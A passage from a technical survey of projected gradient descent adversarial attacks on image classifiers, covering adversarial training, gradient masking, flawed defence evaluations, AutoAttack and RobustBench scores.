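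For example, suppose one perturbation leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong labels. The classifier still answers correctly, although the cross-entropy loss is 0.92. Another perturbation gives the correct label 0.45 and a single wrong label 0.55, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore prefers the harmless perturbation. Cevher describes a remedy in which the attacker maximises the lead of a wrong label over the correct one, trying each wrong label in turn, while the trainer continues to minimise cross-entropy.

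### Training against PGD and Danskin's theorem

To train a network on the min-max problem, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each batch of training images, replaced the images with the perturbed versions, and updated the parameters as usual. They did not use restarts during training, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

It is not obvious that this should work. The trainer wants to lower the worst-case loss, φ(θ) = max L(θ, x + δ, y), but changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is the worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, gives conditions under which the trainer can ignore this complication. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

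∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The trainer can find the worst perturbation, δ*, and hold it fixed while computing the gradient. This works because, for tiny changes to the model's parameters, the worst-case loss behaves like the loss at δ*.

Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because the theorem requires the loss to vary smoothly with the parameters, and common components such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless, since the kinks take up no volume and training will practically never land exactly on one.

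A bigger difficulty is that PGD may find only a local maximum, a perturbation that causes a higher loss than nearby ones but not the highest possible. They reply that this perturbation is still the worst within some smaller region, so the update improves the network against an attacker confined to that region, but this is a weaker result than they need. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, but notes that training works in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

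Ties between perturbations cause a different problem. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at *any* worst perturbation, if it is not zero, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. In Cevher's counterexample, the loss is θδ, with one parameter θ and a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every perturbation gives a loss of zero, so they all tie for the worst. If PGD returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1 and the trainer lowers θ. But any move away from zero, however small, raises the worst-case loss.

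Near-ties seem to be common in real networks, even if exact ties are rare. Cevher reports that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses. An update that defends against one of these perturbations can leave another as the new worst case.

Experiments support PGD training much more strongly than theory does. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training. Latorre and colleagues designed an alternative based on a corrected reading of the theorem, and it improved robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. But PGD training did better for networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

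### The "universal" first-order adversary

A first-order attack uses the gradient of the loss but no higher derivatives. Mądry and colleagues used an experiment and a conjecture to argue that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that a network able to withstand PGD would also withstand every other first-order attack.

The experiment tested how much the result of PGD depends on where it starts, because a neural network's loss has many peaks within the budget and some runs could be expected to end on much lower peaks than others. For five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the experiment ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising, on both ordinary networks and networks trained against PGD. For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme values. They were far lower on the networks trained against PGD.

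The runs found more than one peak in the loss. Their final perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the budget, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. Along the line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which FGSM perturbations never do.

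Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledge that isolated maxima with higher loss may exist, and argue only that such attacks would struggle to find them. They compare this to cryptography, where designers protect a system against attackers with limited computing power rather than every conceivable attacker. They also describe the approach as a path towards "guaranteed" robustness, a claim the experiment cannot support.

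One limitation is that the experiment used only ten images, which are weak evidence about the other 19,990 in the two test sets. If PGD reaches a peak from only one starting point in a million, 100,000 random starts would miss it about 90% of the time. The runs also shared the same loss and update rule, so if either keeps PGD from finding the high peaks on some network, every run will miss them. Later researchers found networks on which this happens.

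Even when losses are tightly clustered, the small differences between them can also affect measured accuracy. An attack succeeds once the loss is high enough to change the label, so a small difference can determine the result for an image close to that point. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 91.8% with one start and 89.3% with 20 starts. The network therefore classified about 250 of the 10,000 test images correctly after the first run but misclassified them after a later one.

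They also cited as evidence the resistance of PGD-trained networks to other attacks. But the main alternative in their white-box tests still used PGD, to maximise a loss function that Carlini and Wagner had proposed in 2016. This tests whether PGD depends on cross-entropy, but not whether a different search method would find more adversarial examples.

### What the first PGD-trained networks scored

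CIFAR-10 results from 2017 show why researchers stopped trusting scores against FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network in three ways and attacked each version with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

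The network in the second row was by far the most robust against FGSM, but seven steps of PGD broke it completely. The network trained on PGD examples had the lowest clean accuracy of the three but was the only one to keep substantial accuracy under PGD. Mądry and colleagues called its robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

The MNIST results were much higher. Without adversarial training, a small network was 99.2% accurate on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. After training against 40 steps of PGD, it had the following white-box scores.

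| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Adding steps to the attack lowered the model's accuracy, as did adding starts. The 89.3% figure came from the attack that used the most computation, and nothing in the trend suggested that it was the true robust accuracy. The model's resistance also depended on the budget used in training, since accuracy fell sharply once the attack's budget rose slightly above 0.3.

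Mądry and colleagues examined the MNIST network and found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Together with the ReLU that follows, such a filter ignores every pixel darker than a threshold, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect. This thresholding suits MNIST digits better than photographs. When they built such features by hand into networks without adversarial training, PGD still fooled those networks on every test image.

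The results also depended on the size of the network. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the task from clean images. The CIFAR-10 network in the table above had layers ten times as wide as those of a standard design. The standard network reached 43.7% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, only slightly less than the wide one, but its accuracy on clean images was 79.4% instead of 87.3%. These results contradicted Kurakin and colleagues' finding that training on iterative examples brings no benefit, although that finding came from the much larger photographs of ImageNet.

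### Why the field adopted PGD

Many defences of the time failed soon after publication, when someone tried a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues invited such attempts on their own network by opening the *mnist challenge* in June 2017. They published their training code and network design but kept the parameters secret. Anyone could submit altered versions of the 10,000 test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and the organisers would report how many the network still classified correctly. They released the parameters in October and began ranking white-box attacks in November. They ran a similar challenge for CIFAR-10 at the same time.

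The MNIST ranking stayed open until May 2022 and became an unplanned test of the first-order conjecture. The organisers' entry, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, left 89.62% accuracy, and the best entry, from August 2021, left 88.00%. Four years of specialised attacks had lowered the bound by 1.6 percentage points. Most of that gap came from PGD's settings rather than the method, since Gowal and colleagues got down to 88.21% with ordinary PGD after tuning its step size, loss and update rule. The conjecture held up well for this network, although the standard settings slightly overstated the network's robustness, but one network trained on MNIST is a narrow basis for a claim about all classifiers.

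These networks also gave researchers a reference point because they withstood attacks. In 2020 Croce and Hein still listed adversarial training among the few defences that nobody had defeated. They called PGD the most popular test of robustness and attributed its popularity to the fact that it takes little computation and performs well in many cases.

PGD also became standard partly because it is convenient. It adds little more than a loop and a clipping operation to FGSM, and a laboratory that has written it for training can use the same code for testing. Software libraries now include it. One of them, Torchattacks, defaults to ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 and a random start, so a tester can run the attack without making any of the choices that the one-pixel example shows are important. The drawback of using the same code for training and testing is that the network is tested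 against the attack it was trained to resist, as FGSM-trained networks were earlier.

PGD remains in routine use. Durgule used it to test small networks on pictures of clothing, with 20 steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget, and three random restarts. An image counted as broken if any restart succeeded. Durgule also tested whether the rise in loss during the attack could measure robustness, but found that networks with clearly different robust accuracies produced similar loss curves.

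Projected gradient descent also works on models that are not strictly classifiers, as long as the attacker can compute the gradient of a suitable loss with respect to the image. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) applied it to LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two openly available models that answer questions about images. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly at larger perturbation budgets.

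## When does projected gradient descent report robustness that is not there?

PGD overstates a model's robustness if it stops too soon, or if gradient masking leaves it without a useful gradient to follow. The FGSM-trained networks that failed under PGD had learned to mask their gradients against a single-step attack. Other models also mask their gradients against multi-step attacks, either by design or as an unintended effect of computer arithmetic.

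### How rounding can stop the attack

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives an image logits (raw class scores) of 2 for the correct class and 0 for the wrong one. The softmax function, which converts logits into probabilities, gives the wrong class a probability p of 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. With z standing for a logit, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = p · ∇ₓ(z_wrong − z_correct)

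and PGD follows its sign towards the wrong class.

Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change which one is larger, so the classifier gives the same answer as before on every image, and its true robust accuracy is unchanged. But the gap between the logits is now 200, and p is about e^−200, or 10^−87. Neural networks commonly run in 32-bit arithmetic, which has no positive number smaller than about 10^−45, so the computer rounds p to zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero at every pixel, so PGD does not move from its starting point.

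PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would do no harm, but rounding the gradient to zero removes the sign too. The attack can still move from starting points where the scaled gap is below about 104, which means the original model gave the correct class a probability below about 74%. PGD may therefore still cause errors on the images that were closest to being misclassified, and the resulting score can look plausible instead of suspiciously perfect. Dividing the logits by 100 before computing the loss fully restores the attack.

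This happened with defensive distillation, a well-known defence. Its designers trained a network with the logits divided by a constant, the temperature, and removed the division after training. Training made the logits larger to compensate for the division. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that at a temperature of 100 the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 482, against 5.8 in an ordinary network, and the gradient usually rounded to zero. The designers had reported that on MNIST their attack's success rate fell from 91% to 0.5% as the temperature rose from 1 to 100. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use a loss computed directly from the logits, succeeded on every image. Dividing the logits by the temperature also made the older L-BFGS search work again, but it did not do the same for FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not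 explain why.

### Missing, random and vanishing gradients

Rounding is one of several ways a defence can remove useful gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all described as robust to white-box attacks but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by a defence's design. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

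Some defences contain a step that has no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Moving a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, although moving it to 0.56 would change the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. Athalye and colleagues' attack runs the real defence to get the model's output, but replaces the rounding with a similar smooth function when it computes the gradient. Here the substitute function can return its input unchanged, which gives it a slope of 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it points in a useful direction.

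One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. An attack using the substitute gradient reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The network had not learned to resist this attack because it had trained against a weaker one.

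Other defences make random changes to the image or the network each time they classify something. A gradient computed for one random draw can be wrong for the next. The remedy is to average the gradient over many draws, since the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓL(t(x))]

where t is the random change. One defence resized each ImageNet photograph at random and padded it with blank pixels. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out and reduced the accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

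A third group of defences cleans the image through a long chain of computations before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps. If each step halves the gradient, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero after about 150 steps; if each step doubles it, the gradient soon becomes too large to store. PixelDefend, which uses an image-generating model to remove perturbations, had a reported accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. An attack using a substitute gradient that skipped the chain reduced it to 9%.

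The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The attacks left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with 47% accuracy, which was consistent with their published result.

### Defences that had passed adaptive tests

After 2018, researchers increasingly tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that almost none did so in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and found attacks that reduced the robustness of every one to substantially below the reported level. The designers of twelve defences confirmed the results, and the designers of the other did not reply.

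One of the thirteen defenses masked its gradients on purpose. Each layer kept only its largest activations (output values) and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which activations are kept, so the loss jumps and its slope at any single point is uninformative. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image at each step of their attack. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, even though the network had also undergone adversarial training.

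Another defence gave logits near 0 for the chosen class and near −200 for the others, much as in the rounding example. Scaling the logits down lowered its accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The defence classified an image by finding which of ten fixed points was nearest to the image's internal features. Tramèr and colleagues therefore ignored the probabilities and used gradient descent to move those features towards the point for a wrong class, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

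Not every defence's accuracy fell to zero. One defence, which blended each image with random others before classifying it, dropped from about 57% to 43.9%. Its underlying network scored 42.5% without the blending, so the network was somewhat robust but the blending added almost nothing.

More recent re-evaluations find similar faults in newer designs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes two cases. Some training settings in TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, mask the gradients and inflate the robustness score. In defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, the standard code computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly, an error that a tool called DiffBreak corrects. The review finds no single procedure that covers deterministic models, randomised models and AI agents. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness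 Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same mistake in privacy research, where testers used fixed attacks with fixed settings to judge whether a defence stops people from reconstructing a model's training data.

Adversarial training has held up better than other defenses. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers clean accuracy and does not protect against types of perturbation not used in training.

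### Errors in running PGD

A model can have useful gradients and still get an inflated score because the tester ran PGD badly. One of the thirteen defences trained several networks together and rewarded them for disagreeing about the incorrect classes, so that one perturbation would be less likely to fool them all. This method should not mask gradients. In the original evaluation, the defence kept 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, against ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues started from the same code and strengthened the attack one change at a time.

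| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A second, different attack on the images still standing | 5% |
| The second attack repeated | 0% |

PGD's settings alone account for 41 of the 48 points. The second attack works in the opposite direction from PGD, starting from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and moving towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. The designers had also run other attacks, but two of them were close variants of PGD that also used ten steps, and such similar attacks tend to fail in the same cases.

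The choice of loss can also make PGD overstate robustness. In another defence's code, PGD moved each pixel in proportion to the gradient instead of using its sign. When a network is confident, the cross-entropy gradient can be 10^−5 or smaller, so these steps barely changed the image. The attack succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy, compared with 32% with a loss whose gradient varies less in size.

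Such errors can come from the software that testers use. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) found that PGD in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image of a run even if an earlier one had fooled the model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attack implementations and scored each by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9%, while another library's version scored 26%. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

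### Checks that expose a failed attack

A tester who doesn't know the true robust accuracy can still notice that an attack has failed, because some results are impossible or very unlikely for an attack that works. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend checks of this kind:

- Doubling the number of steps should make little difference. If accuracy falls, the first attack had not finished. If it rises, the attack is probably discarding adversarial examples that it found along the way.
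- Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, and an attack with no budget limit should bring it to zero, because the attacker could then replace the image with one from another class.
- PGD should do better than FGSM.
- Black-box attacks and random sampling should not succeed where PGD fails. They use less information about the model, so their success suggests that the gradients are misleading.

Carlini and colleagues advise making the last comparison image by image, since an average can hide cases in which only the weaker attack works.

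These checks would have caught several of the failures above. Thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made on a different network. Another defence kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. Its designers took the fall in accuracy up to that budget as evidence against gradient masking, but their code applied logarithms and exponentials in a numerically unstable order. After Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and strengthened the attack, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from 57% to below 5%.

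However, passing the checks does little to prove that the reported robustness is real. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat five such warning signs as a conclusive test. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied paired a classifier with a separate detector for each class. It had no visible masking and came with a sensible adaptive attack, and they at first expected it to survive. But the attack's loss could be lowered by fooling any of the detectors, although only the one for the predicted class mattered. A loss aimed at that detector cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

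Pintor and colleagues automated the checks as six indicators, most of which examine the attack while it runs. One detects a gradient of exactly zero. Another measures whether the loss changes by 10% or more, on average, within a tiny distance of the image. A third checks whether the best loss was still improving noticeably during the last ten steps. The others detect discarded adversarial examples, examples that fool a stand-in model but not the defended one, and attacks that fail even with no budget limit. Each indicator has a corresponding repair. The team applied the indicators to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each defence.

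| Defence | Main faults detected | Original accuracy | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradient | 95% | 1% |
| Keeping only the largest activations | Unstable loss, discarded examples | 67% | 9% |
| Random changes to the image | Unstable loss, discarded examples | 32% | 0% |
| Networks trained to disagree | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector based on noise and distance to an error | Attack unfinished | 77% | 1% |
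| JPEG compression of the image | No gradient, poor stand-in model | 74% | 1% |
| Extra class for rejected images | Attack unfinished | 75% | 3% |

None of the indicators was triggered in two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48%. In the second row, two indicators were still triggered after the repair. A problem probably did remain, because Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of networks of this design to almost zero.

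Pintor and colleagues tested six more models with good reputations for robustness, and at least one indicator gave a warning for each. For every model, the attack failed on some images even without a budget limit. They conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. The warnings are a reason for suspicion, but weaker evidence than the table, because they did not go on to find an attack that lowered the scores. An attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search well within 8/255 of it.

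Durgule (2026) asked whether the path of a PGD attack can also reveal how robust a model is. Durgule trained a small network on clothing images in three ways and recorded the attack step by step on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. Without adversarial training, robust accuracy was zero. Training against a budget of 0.1 gave 73.0% at that budget but only 8.4% at 0.2. Training against 0.2 gave 75.3% at 0.1 and 68.2% at 0.2.

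Durgule's finding that networks with different robustness had similar loss curves is weaker than it appears. The curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two adversarially trained networks also have similar robust accuracy. The large difference between them, 8.4% against 68.2%, occurs at 0.2.

The direction of the gradient is a better guide to the shape of the loss than to robustness. At the first step, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2 (1 means the same direction), yet the second network was at least as robust. Durgule found that the number of steps before the first error separated the networks best. This is partly true by definition, since robust accuracy counts the images that never fail. None of the three networks was built to mask its gradients, so the study doesn't test whether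 the path can expose a false score the way Pintor and colleagues' indicators do.

### Is an adapted attack still a benchmark?

The evidence largely supports the view that these failures come from how PGD is used, not from the method itself. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and many of their successful attacks were PGD with a better loss, a better gradient estimate or more steps. They found that simple attacks worked best, because a tester can work out why a simple attack has failed.

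But that reply is a defence of PGD as a search method, not as a standard test. Any laboratory can repeat twenty steps at a budget of 8/255, whereas the result of an attack redesigned for each model depends on the expert who redesigns it. For example, ME-Net is a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers tested an adversarially trained version with PGD adapted to use a substitute gradient, and it kept about 50% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues also ran adapted PGD on that model, with the same budget and substitute gradient, but they averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions, and accuracy fell to 32%.

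Scores from differently adapted attacks are still valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but ranking models by them is risky. If one model scores 50% and another 45%, the first may be more robust, or its testers may have stopped improving their attack sooner.

Keeping the attack fixed does not solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues argue informally that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, multiplying a classifier's logits by 100 stops ordinary PGD without making the classifier robust. They therefore recommend fixed attacks only as a preliminary check, including AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks. AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

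How reliable a fixed PGD score is depends on the model. Years of stronger attacks have only slightly lowered the scores of networks with ordinary components and ordinary adversarial training. But if a model has a new loss, a random step or a cleaning stage, its score may be high only because the attack failed, and checking this takes work. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to publish their code and trained models, partly because, they report, the 2018 team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

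## What has been added to projected gradient descent, and how robust are image models by present tests?

AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, has been the usual test for image classifiers since 2020. Croce and Hein designed it because PGD's result depends on choices that testers often get wrong, especially the step size and the loss. Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that make these choices automatically. The other two search in different ways and can succeed where PGD fails. Under AutoAttack, the best classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs keeps about 75% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 44% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017.

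### PGD with an automatic step size

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of twice the budget, long enough to carry a pixel across its whole permitted range, and shortens the steps when progress stalls. In AutoAttack each run has 100 steps, with checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a checkpoint, the algorithm halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
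- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. It therefore explores the permitted region with long steps early on and searches around the best image with short steps later. APGD also uses momentum, combining three quarters of the newly computed step with a quarter of the previous move. The tester sets only the number of steps.

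The earlier one-pixel example shows why halving the step helps. Its loss is δ − 1.5δ², and the model is wrong whenever the loss exceeds 0.1. With a fixed step of 0.75, PGD alternated between δ = 0.75 and δ = 0 and never succeeded. Halving the step to 0.375 and restarting from the best point, δ = 0, takes the attack to δ = 0.375, where the loss is 0.164 and the model is wrong.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was small. Average accuracy fell to 54.8% under the most successful fixed-step version and to 54.0% under APGD.

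### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Changing the loss made a bigger difference. Cross-entropy can leave PGD without a gradient when a network's logits are very large, because the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max z_i over i ≠ y) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest wrong-class logit. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive when it is wrong.

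If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If the network multiplies all its logits by 100, the loss is −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5. The factor cancels on every image, so the gradient with respect to the pixels also stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect either, because the formula contains only differences. Carlini and Wagner's loss has the same numerator but no denominator, so it would change from −2 to −200. It avoids the usual rounding problem, but an extreme rescaling could in principle make it fail.

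Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered the average accuracy under fixed-step PGD from 54.8% to 50.5%, about five times the drop from using the automatic step size. Using both lowered it to 48.5%.

AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and then with a targeted form of DLR, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so all of them are targeted. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the targets are the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. The numerator of the targeted loss is the correct class's score minus the target's, and the denominator changes to z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2. With the original denominator, a target in third place would make the numerator and denominator equal, so the loss would stay at −1 and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

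### The boundary attack and the attack without gradients

The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves the image towards the nearest point on that boundary, and repeats the calculation from there. It also pulls the image back towards the original to keep the perturbation small. The attack succeeds if the final perturbation fits within the budget.

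Square Attack, the fourth, uses no gradients, so it can make progress on a network whose gradients are useless. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the model's scores move closer to an error. The squares shrink during the search, which uses up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in order, trying each one only on the images that every earlier attack failed on. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein report the following accuracy under each attack alone and under the combination.

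| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| CIFAR-10 network with very large logits | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
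| CIFAR-10 network that keeps only its largest activations | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell three points below the published score that Croce and Hein list, and just under two points below the 45.8% in the 2017 paper. In the third row, the network appeared almost invulnerable to the cross-entropy attack. In the last row, FAB failed on every image and Square Attack was the most effective. The combined attacks left 18.5% accuracy in that row, which still greatly overstated the design's robustness, since Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack left only 0.16%.

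For 48 of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

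### What RobustBench admits and excludes

AutoAttack made it practical to rank defences by a common test. The RobustBench ranking uses budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and its organisers rerun the attacks instead of relying on submitted scores. They also mark networks trained on extra data, which improves both clean and robust accuracy.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier because no fixed attack tests them reliably:

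- **Classifiers with zero gradients**, such as those that round the pixel values first. These need substitute gradients, which a tester has to adapt to each defence.
- **Classifiers with random components.** The same image can get different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- **Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image.** Computing a gradient through that process is difficult or very expensive.

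They admit that these rules may bias the ranking, but they consider reliable measurement more important than accepting every defence. The exclusions make the scores easier to trust, but the ranking cannot show whether an excluded defence works.

AutoAttack raises a warning when its result looks unreliable, and the RobustBench organisers then try adaptive attacks, which their site describes as complementary to AutoAttack. If any other attack reduces accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the RobustBench ranking lists that figure as well.

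### Current scores

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks in RobustBench with ordinary classifiers in July 2026. The leading entries for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both used MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's internal features after training.

| CIFAR-10 network, budget 8/255 | Year of network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
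| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| First in RobustBench in 2021 | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% |
| First in RobustBench in July 2026 | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

When allowed to change each colour value by at most eight levels out of 255, AutoAttack fooled the 2017 network on 49% of the images that network had first classified correctly. The current leader is substantially more robust, but AutoAttack still fooled it on 20% of the images it had first classified correctly.

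The leading ImageNet network had 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack. An adversarially trained network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 scored 63.4% and 27.6%. The ImageNet perturbation budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the 62.12% would be lower at 8/255.

Robustness still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel reports that the best ordinary classifiers reach a clean accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, 5.9 and 12.2 points above the most robust networks. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. The 30 robust ImageNet networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

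In July 2026, the newest network in the ranking dated from 2024. This could mean that progress has slowed or that researchers have stopped submitting networks, and the ranking alone does not show which.

### Can larger networks close the gap?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether CIFAR-10 robustness simply needs more computing power. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, using image generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

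L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, α and β are fitted constants, while B′ and E′ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but extra computing power cannot bring the total below the third term, E′.

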